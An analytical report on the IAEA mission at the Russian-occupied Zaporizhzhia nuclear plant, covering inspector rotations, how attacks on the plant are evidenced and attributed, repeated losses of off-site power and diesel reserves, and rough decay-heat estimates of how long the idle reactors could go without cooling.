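Until the end of 2024, each new team crossed the front line from Ukrainian-held territory, as Grossi had done. Ukraine's regulator at one point counted two delays in these rotations, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *IAEA mission rotations takes place at all NPPs in Ukraine*.

On 10 December 2024, during a rotation carried out under agreed arrangements, a drone hit a marked IAEA vehicle on the road to the plant. It severely damaged the vehicle but hurt nobody. Ukraine and Russia blamed each other.

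The next rotation was due in February 2025, but fighting near the crossing point forced the IAEA to call it off. The team that had arrived in December could not leave until 1 March. Its replacements had to stay until 23 May, almost twelve weeks. The IAEA told the Board that it had struggled to obtain safety guarantees for its staff.

The danger continues inside the plant, where the team heard about 1,000 rounds of gunfire on 12 July 2025. In June 2026, experts watching a power-line repair near the front had to leave the area several times after seeing unidentified drones, according to Bellona.

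### The route through occupied territory

The team that arrived on 1 March 2025 came through Russia and Russian-occupied territory, the route Ukraine had rejected in 2022. Ukraine's Foreign Ministry protested that the journey violated the country's sovereignty and territorial integrity. It accused Russia of blocking the usual crossing to force the change.

The IAEA cited the safety of its staff in its defence. In its next report to the Board, it described intensive talks with both sides to find "suitable arrangements for safe rotations", which it considered essential to continuing the mission.

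This is a good legal answer, because the route staff take to a power plant does not change who owns it. After the drone strike, Grossi could hardly have ordered his staff to keep using a crossing that neither army would reliably protect. Refusing the other route might have left the plant without observers.

Ukraine's objection is stronger politically. When teams crossed from the Ukrainian side, Russia needed Ukraine's cooperation for every rotation. A route through occupied territory gives Russia much more control over who reaches the plant and when. According to Kommersant, Rosatom's head, Alexey Likhachev, agreed the timing of the November 2026 rotation with Grossi. The plant's management then credited the Russian army, the National Guard and the local Russian police with making the rotation safe.

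The Agency's public language has also shifted. *Update 299*, in July 2025, referred to "Ukraine's Zaporizhzhya Nuclear Power Plant". Bellona observed that the regular updates have not explicitly identified the plant as Ukrainian since March 2026, although the June 2026 report to the Board still did. The Agency's formal position has therefore not borne out Energoatom's 2022 fear, but Ukraine has some reason to be uneasy about the regular updates, which are what most people read.

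## What can the IAEA establish about attacks on Zaporizhzhia?

When something hits the Zaporizhzhia plant, the IAEA team can usually establish what it damaged and whether the damage affects nuclear safety, if the Russian side lets the team reach the place. It can less often establish what caused an explosion. The IAEA does not name the army responsible, and Russia and Ukraine generally blame each other.

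### Four kinds of statement

The IAEA's reports combine what its team saw, what it heard, what others told it and what it concluded. The wording usually shows which is which:

| Basis | Usual wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | "observed" | Scorching on the roof of Unit 6, April 2024 |
| Heard | "heard" | More than a dozen blasts, November 2022 |
| Told by others | "informed", "reportedly", "alleged" | The killing of the chief engineer, July 2026 |
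| Concluded | "assessed", "unlikely", "consistent with" | The cooling tower fire probably did not start at the base, August 2024 |

In September 2025 the plant told the IAEA team that several artillery shells had landed about 400 metres from its outside diesel store and set vegetation alight, according to Perepechko in *IAEA recorded shelling near the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant*. The team had heard shelling for about two hours, including three explosions near the plant, and could see smoke from the main administration building. The IAEA concluded that the plant's account was consistent with these observations, but its experts had not yet visited the reported impact site. The noise and smoke made shelling very likely but could not confirm how close the shells had come to the diesel store.

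In August 2022 the IAEA's information about attacks came from Ukraine. Most of it now comes from the plant's Russian-controlled management, which has much more reason to report Ukrainian attacks than Russian fire. A count of the attacks in the IAEA's updates will therefore be skewed toward Ukrainian attacks. The IAEA's team at the plant partly corrects for this by reporting what it hears. In April 2024 it repeatedly heard outgoing artillery fire from near the plant, according to the IAEA's *Update 221* (2024). Only Russia holds the ground there, so the guns were almost certainly Russian, although the IAEA did not say so.

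### The shelling of 2022

The IAEA still had no staff at the plant when shells hit it on 6 August 2022, and it attributed the details of the attack to Ukraine. Ukraine said the shelling had injured a guard, damaged walls, a roof and windows near the dry store for spent fuel, and cut cables to radiation detectors. The IAEA's experts based their own safety assessment on that account. Ukraine also reported hits on the plant's nitrogen and oxygen station, its fire station and the raised walkways staff use to reach the reactors.

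In early September the team saw damage that matched much of this. Shells had hit the walkway between the reactors, the training building, the building with the central security alarm station and a container of monitoring equipment near the spent-fuel store. The IAEA reported that they had also damaged a tank of turbine oil. Workers had already repaired some of the damage. The IAEA did not identify who had fired the shells. On 3 September the experts moved to the ground floor of the administration building because of renewed shelling nearby.

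The evidence is better for the attack of 19–20 November, because the team was living at the plant. In the IAEA's *Update 128* (2022), Grossi described "what appeared to be renewed shelling" and said the experts had heard more than a dozen blasts in a short period that morning. Ukrinform's *IAEA on shelling of ZNPP* reports that the plant's managers provided the list of damage at that stage.

The next day, four experts toured the site. The IAEA's *Update 130* (2022) lists several impacts on the main road beside the reactors, two on the roof of an auxiliary building, leaking tanks of non-radioactive water and a compressed-air pipe hit by shrapnel. The team confirmed the damage that the plant's managers had reported to the water tanks and cooling sprinklers. The managers had also listed an electrical cable, which the published findings do not mention. The experts found the spent fuel and radioactive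 waste intact and saw no immediate safety concern.

The visit established that heavy shelling had occurred and that it had not damaged key equipment. It did not establish who was firing, and Grossi referred to those responsible as "whoever is shelling".

### Vehicles, drones and mines

The team can also check claims about what the Russian army keeps at the plant. In July and August 2022 Ukraine told the IAEA that Russian forces had put military equipment in two turbine halls, and on 24 August its regulator counted more than 40 pieces on the site. The experts then saw army trucks in both halls and more vehicles under the walkway between the reactors, which confirmed the location but not the Ukrainian total. In this case the IAEA did name the army, because its staff had seen Russian soldiers and vehicles.

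Later claims have been harder to settle. In May 2024 there were reports that Russia had set up a training base for drone operators, with launch pads, near Unit 6 and the training centre. The IAEA replied that its experts had seen no sign of a base or launch pads "within the site perimeter", and that they had asked to go onto the roof of a nearby laboratory. The training centre is just outside the perimeter, so the reply did not cover the alleged activity near it.

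The search for mines in 2023 took most of the summer. In June, after reports of mines near the cooling pond, Grossi visited the pond and saw none. The IAEA added that it already knew of mines outside the plant's perimeter and at particular places inside it. The plant's security staff had described those mines as defensive.

In early July each side accused the other of preparing to sabotage the plant. The IAEA's *Update 171* (2023) reported no visible mines or explosives in the areas its experts had inspected. The experts needed to see the roofs of Units 3 and 4, parts of the turbine halls and parts of the cooling system to confirm that there were none. About two weeks later, *Update 174* (2023) reported that they had inspected more reactor buildings and found no mines or explosives, but were still waiting to see the roofs.

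On 23 July the experts found directional anti-personnel mines, which throw fragments one way, between the plant's inner and outer fences. The mines faced away from the plant, in an area that operating staff could not enter. The plant told the team that the mines were "a military decision" in an area the military controlled. The IAEA assessed that an explosion there should not affect the safety systems, but said that the mines breached its standards and added to the pressure on staff.

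The team reached the two roofs on 3 August and saw no explosives, according to the IAEA's *Update 177* (2023). It had been asking for access for about a month. The finding is weak evidence about whether explosives were there in early July, when the accusations were at their height, because soldiers could have removed them in the meantime.

The mines between the fences are a rare case where the reports effectively identify who was responsible. The plant's managers did not blame Ukraine, and only Russia's military controlled that strip.

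### The drone strikes of April 2024

On 7 April 2024 drones hit the plant in what the IAEA called the first direct attack since November 2022. Its experts found drone remains at all three places they visited. On the roof of Unit 6 they saw light scorching at the top of the dome. While they were there, Russian troops fired at what appeared to be another drone, and there was an explosion near the reactor building. Outside a laboratory the experts saw bloodstains, which indicated at least one casualty, beside a damaged military supply vehicle.

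This evidence is among the strongest the team has gathered about any attack, because it includes wreckage, fresh damage and the team's own experience of a drone alert. The team established what type of weapon was used and that the damage did not compromise safety. Grossi also said that the strike could have undermined the reactor's containment, but the damage the IAEA described does not show that the containment came close to failing.

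The IAEA also thought the drone at Unit 6 was aimed at surveillance and communications equipment. The choice of target is a clue to who attacked, although the IAEA did not treat it as one. Ukraine had an obvious military reason to hit Russian surveillance equipment and an army vehicle. Russia could have chosen the same targets to make a staged attack convincing, but that would have meant wounding or killing at least one person on its own side. Ukraine denied responsibility.

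The plant reported five other drone incidents between 5 and 9 April, at places including the port and the training centre. It refused the team access to any of the sites on security grounds. At 11.05 a.m. on 9 April, the team heard rifle fire and then a loud explosion when, according to the plant, a drone blew up on the training centre's roof in the last of the five incidents.

Grossi called the attack of 7 April a clear violation of the Five Principles. He did not have to name the attacker, because the principles forbid attacks by either side. But if he does not name the attacker, other governments have nobody in particular to put pressure on.

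### The cooling tower fire of August 2024

On the evening of 11 August 2024, a fire broke out in one of the plant's two cooling towers. Russia blamed a Ukrainian drone. Ukraine accused Russia of starting the fire deliberately or through negligence. In one Ukrainian account, the Russians had burned tyres at the tower's base. The fire did not endanger nuclear safety because the reactors were all in cold shutdown and did not need the towers.

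The experts inspected the base of the cooling tower the next day and found no remains of tyres or a drone, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA experts continue Zaporizhzhia cooling tower fire investigation*. The ash and debris there looked largely undisturbed. The worst damage seemed to be about ten metres up, where nozzles spray the water to be cooled. The experts collected burnt plastic and noticed no smell of sulphur, which burning tyres would probably have left. They judged that the smell came from plastic, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

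The plant did not let the team climb to the nozzles or enter the basin below, citing safety. On 13 August the experts stayed on the ground while plant staff filmed the damage above and then showed them the footage. It showed no foreign objects, according to the IAEA's *Update 244* (2024). The IAEA concluded that the main fire was unlikely to have started at the base.

This weakened the tyre explanation but did not prove that a drone caused the fire. The plant's director, Yuriy Chernichuk, suggested that a drone carrying petrol or napalm had flown in through the top, which would explain why the fire was so high and spread so fast. Someone could also have started a fire at that level by hand or by accident. No drone parts are visible in the footage, which counts slightly against Chernichuk's theory, but the fire could have destroyed them, or they could have fallen into the basin that the team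 could not enter. The pictures also came from an organisation that had already blamed Ukraine.

Grossi climbed about 15 metres inside the tower in early September. Afterwards, in the IAEA's *Update 248* (2024), he said the Agency was still trying "to establish what happened".

### The attacks of 2026

After the reported drone strike on the Unit 6 turbine hall on 30 May 2026, the IAEA said its team had seen hatch damage consistent with a drone impact, according to Sputnik Mundo's *Los daños en la central nuclear de Zaporozhie coinciden con los efectos* (2026). Russia said Ukraine had attacked the building deliberately. The damage supports the claim that a drone hit the hatch, but the IAEA can't determine from it who was flying the drone or what they were aiming at.

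A month later, drones hit the fire station in Enerhodar, which backs up the plant's own fire brigade. The team went there the next day, 1 July, and saw damage to the building and several fire engines, according to Xinhua's *Drone attacks damage fire station backing Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, says IAEA chief* (2026). The IAEA concluded that the station had lost most of its capacity. The attack reduced nuclear safety even though it did not hit the plant itself.

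The evidence for the mid-July attacks is thinner. The plant reported that drone strikes in Enerhodar on three successive days caused casualties among workers and hit homes, shops and the hospital. According to World Nuclear News, the IAEA itself observed only smoke in the direction of the hospital.

On 15 July the IAEA announced that Russia had informed it that a drone strike near the site had killed the plant's chief engineer. Rosatom named him as Alexander Yakovlev and said that his driver also died when the drone hit their vehicle at the edge of the plant's industrial area. Grossi condemned the "reported incident", and "reported" was appropriate because the announcement relied on Russian information. But he also called it an attack on the plant's management, which that information alone could not support. The drone pilot may have targeted Yakovlev personally or may simply have seen a vehicle.

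August brought more attacks:

- On 2 August Rosatom's head, Alexey Likhachev, said that a Ukrainian drone had hit the gallery that connects all six units, according to Sputnik's *Situation in Energodar Remains Extremely Tense as Ukrainian Attacks Continue Daily* (2026).
- In the middle of the month drones hit a bus stop and the plant's industrial zone, killing one person and injuring 16, according to the Russian magazine Profile's *Гросси назвал атаки на остановку и промзону ЗАЭС неприемлемыми* (2026). The plant's director called it the worst thing that had happened to the station. Russia said that Ukraine had also derailed a visit Grossi had planned for 20–21 August.
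- On 25 August a drone injured two workers near the cooling pond, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi'den Zaporijya Nükleer Santrali'ne İHA saldırısı sonrası itidal çağrısı*.
- On 26 August one drone exploded at the dry store for spent fuel and another hit a sprinkler system that serves the reactors. Radiation levels remained stable, the IAEA announced, as reported in Teknisk Ukeblad's *IAEA*.

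The strike at the spent-fuel store is the most worrying of these, although the thick concrete casks there offer good protection against a small drone. Stable radiation levels are strong evidence that no cask leaked, but they do not indicate who launched the drone. The IAEA condemned the attacks without naming anyone.

### Why the IAEA does not name the attacker

Grossi explained the policy at the UN in 2024. He said the IAEA is an agency of inspectors and would need "indisputable evidence" that a weapon had come from a certain place, World Nuclear News reported.

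Such evidence is hard to get. A specialist can estimate a shell's direction from a fresh crater and identify the munition from its fragments. The direction would help at Zaporizhzhia, because Ukraine holds the land across the river to the north and Russia holds the land to the south. A drone can approach from any side, so investigators need its electronics or a recording of its signals. Even those may not show who launched it, because both armies use many of the same commercial parts. The IAEA's experts are there for nuclear safety, security and safeguards, not to investigate weapons.

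The IAEA team also depends on Russia to take it to the scene. In November 2022, plant staff were already repairing damage and clearing the site on the day of the team's inspection. If the team arrives late or not at all, Russia has time to remove or add evidence. An IAEA finding against Ukraine would be open to challenge for that reason alone.

The lack of a mandate to identify attackers is a weaker excuse, because the member states could try to give the IAEA one. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a comparable technical body, did not name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria until its members voted in 2018 to let it. But a similar vote at the IAEA would not get investigators past the Russian guards.

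Grossi also sets a higher standard of proof for the origin of an attack than the IAEA applies to other questions. The agency called one explanation of the cooling tower fire "unlikely", and it could in principle assess where an attack probably came from in the same way.

The IAEA probably also avoids assigning blame because it needs both armies to cooperate. Russia could refuse the next rotation of experts if the Agency blamed it, and blaming Ukraine could lose the Agency Kyiv's trust. Its silence therefore does not prove that it has no idea who was responsible.

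### What outside investigators found

Responsibility is clearest for the first attack, when Russian forces seized the plant in March 2022. NPR, the American public broadcaster, analysed more than four hours of security-camera video from that night. The footage showed Russian forces repeatedly firing heavy weapons towards the reactor buildings, according to Michigan Public's *Video analysis reveals Russian attack on Ukrainian nuclear plant veered near disaster* (2022). NPR judged the assault far more dangerous than early assessments had suggested.

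The best-known study of that summer's shelling is *Danger Zone*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, a British non-profit that investigates conflicts using public material. The Centre matched landmarks in videos and photographs to maps and satellite images, and concluded that Russian military vehicles were near Unit 2 on 2 August and beside Unit 5 on 29 August.

The Centre also examined a video, filmed from the Ukrainian side of the river, of a rocket launcher firing on the night of 2–3 September, while IAEA experts were at the plant. The video shows the nuclear plant and the neighbouring coal-fired power station, and the Centre used them to place the launcher between the two. A Russian Telegram channel had claimed that the rockets came from the other side of the reservoir, but that claim did not fit their path in the video.

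The Insider, which published the video, had said that the launcher was firing from the plant's own territory, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022). The location the Centre gave for the launcher is less damning but better supported, and it is good evidence that Russia fired rockets from close to the plant.

The Centre's evidence about who shelled the area is much weaker. It comes from one crater in a street in Enerhodar, about 4.5 kilometres from the plant. In a video, more dirt lay to the left of the crater than to the right. Shells tend to throw soil forwards, so the Centre inferred that this one had come from the right, and traced that direction back to Russian-held land.

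No one from the Centre measured the crater, and a direction estimated from video could be quite inaccurate. The study also gives two dates for the strike, 1 and 2 September. At most, the crater shows that one Russian shell hit the town. That is not enough to support the Centre's conclusion that Russian forces had very probably been shelling Enerhodar since August. It also provides no evidence about the shells that hit the plant. Ukraine's General Staff said on 2 September that it had carried out precision strikes around the town.

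After the November 2022 shelling, one Russian military blogger watched a video filmed by Chechen troops and thought the shells had come from Russian-held positions south of the plant, according to *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 21* (2022) from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group. His view is interesting because he had no obvious reason to embarrass his own side, but it was only one man's impression of a video.

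Greenpeace has used satellite images to blame Russia for damage to the plant's power supply, according to Odessa Journal's *Greenpeace Ukraine blames Russian attacks for ongoing power losses at Zaporizhzhia NPP*.

Ukraine has acknowledged some operations at or near the plant. In July 2022 its Defence Ministry announced that a drone attack on Russian positions there had killed three soldiers. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of military intelligence, said in 2023 that his units had tried three times to capture Enerhodar and the plant. In October 2024 his service killed the plant's head of security with a car bomb in Enerhodar. These operations show that Ukraine is willing to attack Russian forces and officials around the plant, which makes Russian claims about some of the drone strikes more plausible. They do not show that Ukraine has ever aimed at a reactor.

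### The complaints from Kyiv and Moscow

According to Cyprus Mail (2022), Ukraine says Russia stages attacks on the plant to weaken foreign support for Kyiv and create a pretext for cutting the plant off from Ukraine's grid. On this view, an appeal for restraint by "all parties" shields Russia by making Ukraine sound equally responsible. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 6* (2022) noted that the IAEA's report of that day described many ways Russian forces were endangering the plant but did not try to determine who had shelled it.

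Russia makes the opposite complaint. In September 2022 Likhachev said the IAEA knew "full well" who was attacking the plant and was letting politics affect its work, according to Arms Control Today's *Ukraine Shuts Down Zaporizhzhia*. After the cooling tower fire, Russia's ambassador in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, urged Grossi to name the culprit and said silence "only encourages new strikes", Nuclear Engineering International reported. In August 2026 Moscow accused the IAEA of "insufficient efforts" to keep the plant safe, according to PressTV's *Russia says Ukraine again attempted to strike Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026).

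Russia and Ukraine both expect the facts to favour them. After the drone strikes of April 2024, each asked for an urgent meeting of the IAEA's Board of Governors, according to the agency's *Update 222* (2024).

Ukraine's complaint is strongest on the Russian military presence. The IAEA could say more plainly whose mines lay between the fences and whose artillery was firing from beside the plant, since neither requires forensic analysis. Russia's complaint has more force on the drone strikes since 2024, several of which hit things that Ukraine had a reason to attack. But Russia controls the sites and most of the wreckage, so if it wants a finding against Ukraine, it could start by giving the IAEA team prompt access to every place it says a drone has hit.

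The IAEA's refusal to accuse anyone without proof is sound for shells and drones of unknown origin, but it leaves others free to assign blame. On 28 August 2026 RIA Novosti ran a headline in which Grossi called attacks "by the Ukrainian armed forces" unacceptable, though RIA's own summary beneath it mentioned only attacks on the plant's territory. In October the state broadcaster RT similarly attributed an attack to Ukraine in its headline about the IAEA inspecting the site, *МАГАТЭ провело осмотр места атаки ВСУ на ЗАЭС 5 октября* (2026). An IAEA inspection or condemnation is evidence that something happened at the plant, but not that the IAEA has accepted either side's account of who did it.

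## How dangerous are the losses of power and cooling water?

By 5 December 2026, the Zaporizhzhia plant had lost all its outside power 28 times during the war, including 16 times in 2026. No fuel overheated, because the plant could make its own electricity each time. The main danger is a station blackout, in which the outside lines are down and the emergency generators also break down or run out of diesel. The reactors have been idle for more than four years, so operators would probably have days to restore cooling, rather than the hours they might have had in 2022. Cooling water is a smaller problem as long as the reactors stay shut down.

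### From ten power lines to one

Of the plant's four 750 kV lines, only the Dniprovska still worked by the summer of 2025. The plant told the IAEA that it had no recent information about the condition of two of the others, and that the fourth, the South Donbasska, was still unavailable after some maintenance.

Besides the Dniprovska line, the plant's only usable line was the 330 kV backup, Ferosplavna-1, and often only one of the two was live. Ferosplavna-1 was out for more than three weeks in February and March 2024, according to the IAEA's *Update 216* (2024). From 7 May 2025 the plant again depended on Dniprovska alone, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia loses off-site power for first time in 19 months*. In early 2026 Ferosplavna-1 was out for another 23 days, until crews reconnected it on 5 March, according to the IAEA's *Update 343*.

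The plant then had two power lines for 19 days. On 24 March it lost the Dniprovska line, which left it with only the backup, according to the IAEA's *Update 345*. The damage is on a stretch above the Dnipro river, which is the front line there, according to the IAEA's *Update 346* (2026). Crews worked on the line in June under a local ceasefire, but it was still out of service at the end of November.

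### The 28 losses

The IAEA's running count gives five total losses in 2022, three in 2023, none in 2024, four in 2025 and 16 in 2026.

| Loss | Date | Time without outside power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probably 25 August 2022 | Not known |
| 2 | 8 October 2022 | Until the next day |
| 3 | 12 October 2022 | Several hours |
| 4 | 2–4 November 2022 | Two days |
| 5 | 23 November 2022 | Until the next day |
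| 6 | 9 March 2023 | About 11 hours |
| 7 | 22 May 2023 | More than 5 hours |
| 8 | 2 December 2023 | Several hours |
| 9 | 4 July 2025 | 3½ hours |
| 10 | 23 September–23 October 2025 | 30 days |
| 11, 12 | Late 2025 | Not known |
| 13 | 14 April 2026 | Up to 1½ hours |
| 14 | 16 April 2026 | About 40 minutes |
| 15 | 26 April 2026 | About 1 hour |
| 16 | Late May 2026 | About 1 hour |
| 17 | 2 June 2026 | About 20 minutes |
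| 18 | 5–6 June 2026 | 15 hours |
| 19 | 10 June 2026 | Not known |
| 20 | 20 June 2026 | Not known |
| 21 | Early July 2026 | Not known |
| 22 | 14 July 2026 | Brief |
| 23, 24, 25 | 1, 4 and 8 August 2026 | Not known |
| 26 | 20 August–7 September 2026 | 18 days |
| 27 | 8 November 2026 | 15 hours |
| 28 | 25 November–5 December 2026 | 10½ days |

The losses of off-site power in 2022 came close together. Shelling cut the last 750 kV line on 8 October (IAEA, *Update 114*, 2022), and the line failed again four days later (IAEA, *Update 116*, 2022). In November both remaining lines needed repair, and the plant ran on diesel for two days (IAEA, *Update 124*, 2022). After December 2023, the next total loss came 19 months later, on 4 July 2025 (IAEA, *Update 300*, 2025).

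Some Ukrainian counts of the power losses are one higher than the IAEA's. h.ua's *Запорізька АЕС відновила живлення після 27-го знеструмлення* (2026) calls the loss of 8 November 2026 the 27th in its headline but also lists Ukrainian news stories that call it the 28th. It describes the loss as the 16th of the year, which would fit a total of 28, because there had been 12 by the end of 2025. The IAEA counted the next loss, on 25 November, as the 28th.

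The two counts still agreed in June. Energoatom's *Zaporizhzhia NPP experienced another blackout* (2026) described the power loss of 2 June as the 17th of the war and the fifth of the year, and Ukraine's energy ministry described the loss of 20 June as the 20th. The extra event must therefore fall between 20 June and 8 November. It may have been a very short interruption, or one that the Ukrainian side counted as two.

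Reported durations also differ slightly. On 26 April the line was disconnected for about 60 minutes, according to the IAEA's *Update 348* (2026), while Energoatom, as reported by RBC-Ukraine, said the plant ran on its generators for an hour and a half. Both figures can be right, because operators keep generators running for a while after a line comes back.

The number of power losses is a poor guide to the danger. It rose from four in 2025 to 16 in 2026, but the plant spent about a month without outside power in each year. One outage accounts for nearly all of that time in 2025, and two for nearly all of it in 2026. In a 20-minute outage the generators have to start, but in an 18-day outage they also have to keep running, and someone has to be able to deliver fuel.

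### Why the losses became so frequent

With one line left, any fault on it is a total loss. When there were two, both had to fail at once.

Dependence on a single line does not fully explain how often the plant has lost power. Between 7 May and 23 September 2025 it also had only one line, the main Dniprovska line, and lost power only once before the month-long outage began. After 24 March 2026 it depended on the backup line, Ferosplavna-1, and lost power on average every 16 days. The backup line has been much less reliable than the main one, partly because it depends on equipment across the river from the plant, within easy reach of drones.

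The reported causes of the 2026 power losses include military activity and thunderstorms. A drone strike on the Nikopolska substation, on the Ukrainian side of the river, caused the 2 June loss, according to UNN's *Zaporizhzhia NPP once again temporarily plunged into blackout for the seventeenth time*. Eight days later, another attack on a substation across the river cut the line, according to an IAEA statement published by CGTN (2026). The IAEA also linked the losses of early July, 20 August and 25 November to military activity. Thunderstorms reportedly caused the 14 July loss, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *ZNPP grid fragility worsens*. The causes of several other losses remain unknown.

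Ukrainian officials have sometimes assigned blame before the cause was known. On the morning of 14 April, the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) said it was still clarifying why the line had disconnected. The same day, Energoatom's *Zaporizhzhia NPP lost all off-site power for an hour and a half* (2026) blamed the occupiers' incompetence. After the loss of 20 June, the ministry blamed Russian military action, but CGTN reported that the IAEA's team had been told of a problem with the plant's internal power lines. The plant's Russian-controlled managers had little to gain from inventing a fault of their own, so their explanation is more credible here.

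### What the IAEA found at the substations

A substation changes the voltage of electricity and switches it between lines. Each of Ukraine's nuclear plants depends on several, some far away, and since September 2024 the IAEA has sent teams to inspect the most important ones.

The mission of 29 July to 8 August 2025 visited seven substations. Its members recorded the damage, looked at the protection around the equipment and assessed what the damage meant for the plants. They found that two more air attacks had taken place at these substations that year. Most of the substations were operating, but some worked only partly because repairs were still under way, the IAEA reported.

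By December, a 12-day mission to more than ten substations had found the grid in its worst condition since the inspections began, according to an IAEA update on ReliefWeb. In April 2026 the Agency sent its seventh mission, to visit 14 substations.

These missions are one of the few ways the IAEA can examine the Ukrainian side of a power failure. After the power loss on 4 July 2025, the regulator first told the IAEA only that the line had disconnected during air raid alarms, while the substation's staff were sheltering. IAEA staff learned about the drone debris four weeks later, when they visited the Dniprovska substation. The missions also help the IAEA decide what equipment and advice to offer. They cannot protect transformers from drones, and large transformers are slow and expensive to replace.

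### What happens when the last line fails

The power loss of 25 November 2026 began at 5.28 a.m., when the Ferosplavna-1 power line disconnected. Protective switches cut off a faulty line almost at once. Automatic equipment then normally tries to reconnect it, since many faults, such as those caused by lightning, clear by themselves. If the line stays dead, the plant's safety equipment has no power until the generators start.

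Only four of the plant's 19 emergency generators were on standby that morning. All 19 had started when the plant lost off-site power on 14 July, and operators returned them to standby one by one after the line came back. Using fewer generators saves fuel and reduces wear but leaves less margin for error. If several of the four had failed to start, staff would have had to bring others into service themselves.

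In ordinary conditions the idle plant needs little power. Energoatom said in World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026) that the plant was drawing 11 megawatts (MW) on the evening of 7 September. That is about 0.2 per cent of what its reactors could once produce. In November operators reduced the plant's demand further by turning off the heating and most of the cooling pumps, so that two generators were enough to power it.

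Letting the coolant warm up like this is very different from a failure of cooling, because operators could still restart the pumps. But nobody would choose to run a nuclear plant this way. According to World Nuclear News, Grossi said that the cold and the decision to run safety equipment only periodically underlined the difficulties staff faced.

On 1 December the plant told the IAEA that it had received 100 tonnes of diesel. Crews repaired the line four days later.

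### How long the diesel lasts

Reports usually give the plant's diesel stock as a number of days:

| Date | Reported reserve |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | 10 days |
| March 2024 | More than 20 days |
| August 2025 | About 20 days |
| 14 July 2026 | More than 10 days |
| 29 August 2026 | About 10 days |
| 8 November 2026 | About two weeks, for a limited number of generators |
| 27 November 2026 | More than 10 days, for two generators |

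These figures are hard to compare because daily fuel consumption depends on how many generators are running and how much load they carry. On 29 August 2026, nine days into that month's outage, the plant had enough fuel for about ten more days, according to RBC-Ukraine's *IAEA warns Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant could face total blackout in 10 days*. The outage lasted another nine days. Yet on 8 November the IAEA estimated that the reserve would last about two weeks, according to The Moscow Times' *Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant Relying on Generators Again After Losing Internal Power Supply* (2026), even though the plant had reportedly received no fuel since March.

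The most likely explanation is that the plant was using less diesel. By early September it had cut the number of running generators to two to make the fuel last (Katola, 2026, *Russia burns occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's last-resort generators as everyday power*). A ten-day reserve in November therefore probably meant much less diesel than a ten-day reserve in 2022.

The delivery of 1 December was also small. A large diesel generator burns roughly 0.2 kilograms of fuel per kilowatt-hour. If the two running generators together supplied 5 MW, they would use about 25 tonnes a day, so the 100 tonnes delivered would last about four days. The fuel would last longer at a lower load, but the delivery would still fall far short of restoring the 2024 reserve.

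The outage of August and September 2026 was probably the closest the plant has come to a station blackout. Grossi said afterwards that one had been possible as the diesel ran down. The IAEA was less worried about a blackout during the longer outage of 2025, when Grossi concluded from the plant's information that the generators had reliably powered the cooling of the reactors and the pools, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA talking to both sides as Zaporizhzhia power loss continues*. Fuel deliveries were still arriving as needed that summer. By 2026 the fighting was cutting off both the plant's electricity and the diesel its emergency generators need to replace it.

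### How much heat the fuel still gives off

Engineers can estimate decay heat with the Way–Wigner formula:

P/P₀ = 0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

P is the decay heat and P₀ is the heat the reactor produced at full power. T is how long the reactor ran and t is the time since it stopped, both in seconds. Each Zaporizhzhia reactor produces about 3,000 MW of heat at full power, a third of which becomes electricity. Suppose a reactor ran for three years, or about 94.7 million seconds.

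One day after shutdown, t is 86,400. The first term in the brackets is 0.1030 and the second is 0.0254, so the difference is 0.0776. Multiplying by 0.0622 gives 0.0048, so the core produces about 0.5 per cent of its full power, or 14 MW. Four years after shutdown, the two terms are 0.0240 and 0.0214, so they almost cancel out and the core produces about 0.5 MW.

If cooling stops and the water reaches boiling point, this heat turns it to steam. Boiling off a kilogram of water already at 100°C takes 2.26 megajoules.

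| Time since shutdown | Decay heat of one core | Water boiled off per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 14 MW | 23 tonnes |
| 30 days | 5 MW | 8 tonnes |
| 1 year | 1.4 MW | 2.3 tonnes |
| 4 years | 0.5 MW | 0.7–0.8 tonnes |

Replacing the water after one day would take powerful pumps. After four years it would take about 12 litres a minute, which a garden hose can deliver.

The formula is a rough guide, and it is least accurate over long periods. It treats the decay of hundreds of radioactive substances as one smooth curve, which works well for the first few months, but after several years most of the heat comes from a few substances, each with its own rate of decay. The formula also leaves out the heat from plutonium and other heavy elements, and it assumes that all the fuel spent three years at full power, although operators replace part of a core at each refuelling.

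Some of these errors raise the result and others lower it, but the result for four years is almost certainly too high. Spent fuel from this kind of reactor typically gives off two or three kilowatts per tonne at that age. A core with about 70 tonnes of uranium would produce about 0.2 MW, less than half the formula's figure.

### How long before the fuel is damaged

Public estimates of how long operators would have to prevent overheating have varied widely, mainly because they apply to different times. In August 2022, when two reactors were still running, Petro Kotin, then head of Energoatom, warned that if the backup power failed, engineers would have about 90 minutes to prevent dangerous overheating. At Fukushima, the fuel in Unit 1 began to melt within hours of losing its cooling, less than a day after the reactor had been at full power.

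The heat calculation gives a very different result for 2026. Suppose a reactor holds 300 tonnes of coolant at 40°C. With 0.5 MW of heat and no cooling, the water would warm by a little over one degree an hour and start to boil after about two days. If 100 tonnes then had to boil away before the top of the fuel was exposed, that would take another five or six days. With the more realistic 0.2 MW, heating and boiling would together take two weeks or more.

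This is an illustration, and a proper safety analysis could give a different figure. A leak would shorten the time. Stopping the pumps to save diesel would also shorten it, because the water would start out warmer. But heat would escape through the pipes and walls, and staff could add water, with fire engines if necessary.

Energoatom still describes every loss of power as a direct risk of a radiation accident if the generators fail, which is true but leaves out how long the accident would take to develop. An accident now would require the lines and generators to stay out of action for days, with nobody able to bring in a mobile generator, diesel or a working hose. That would be almost inconceivable in peacetime and is still unlikely at Zaporizhzhia, but the fighting that cuts the power can also keep help away.

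### What could escape

Time has also changed what an accident could release. Iodine-131, which caused thousands of thyroid cancers after Chernobyl, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, and no significant amount is left at Zaporizhzhia. Caesium-137, which contaminates land for decades, has a half-life of 30 years, so more than 90 per cent of it remains.

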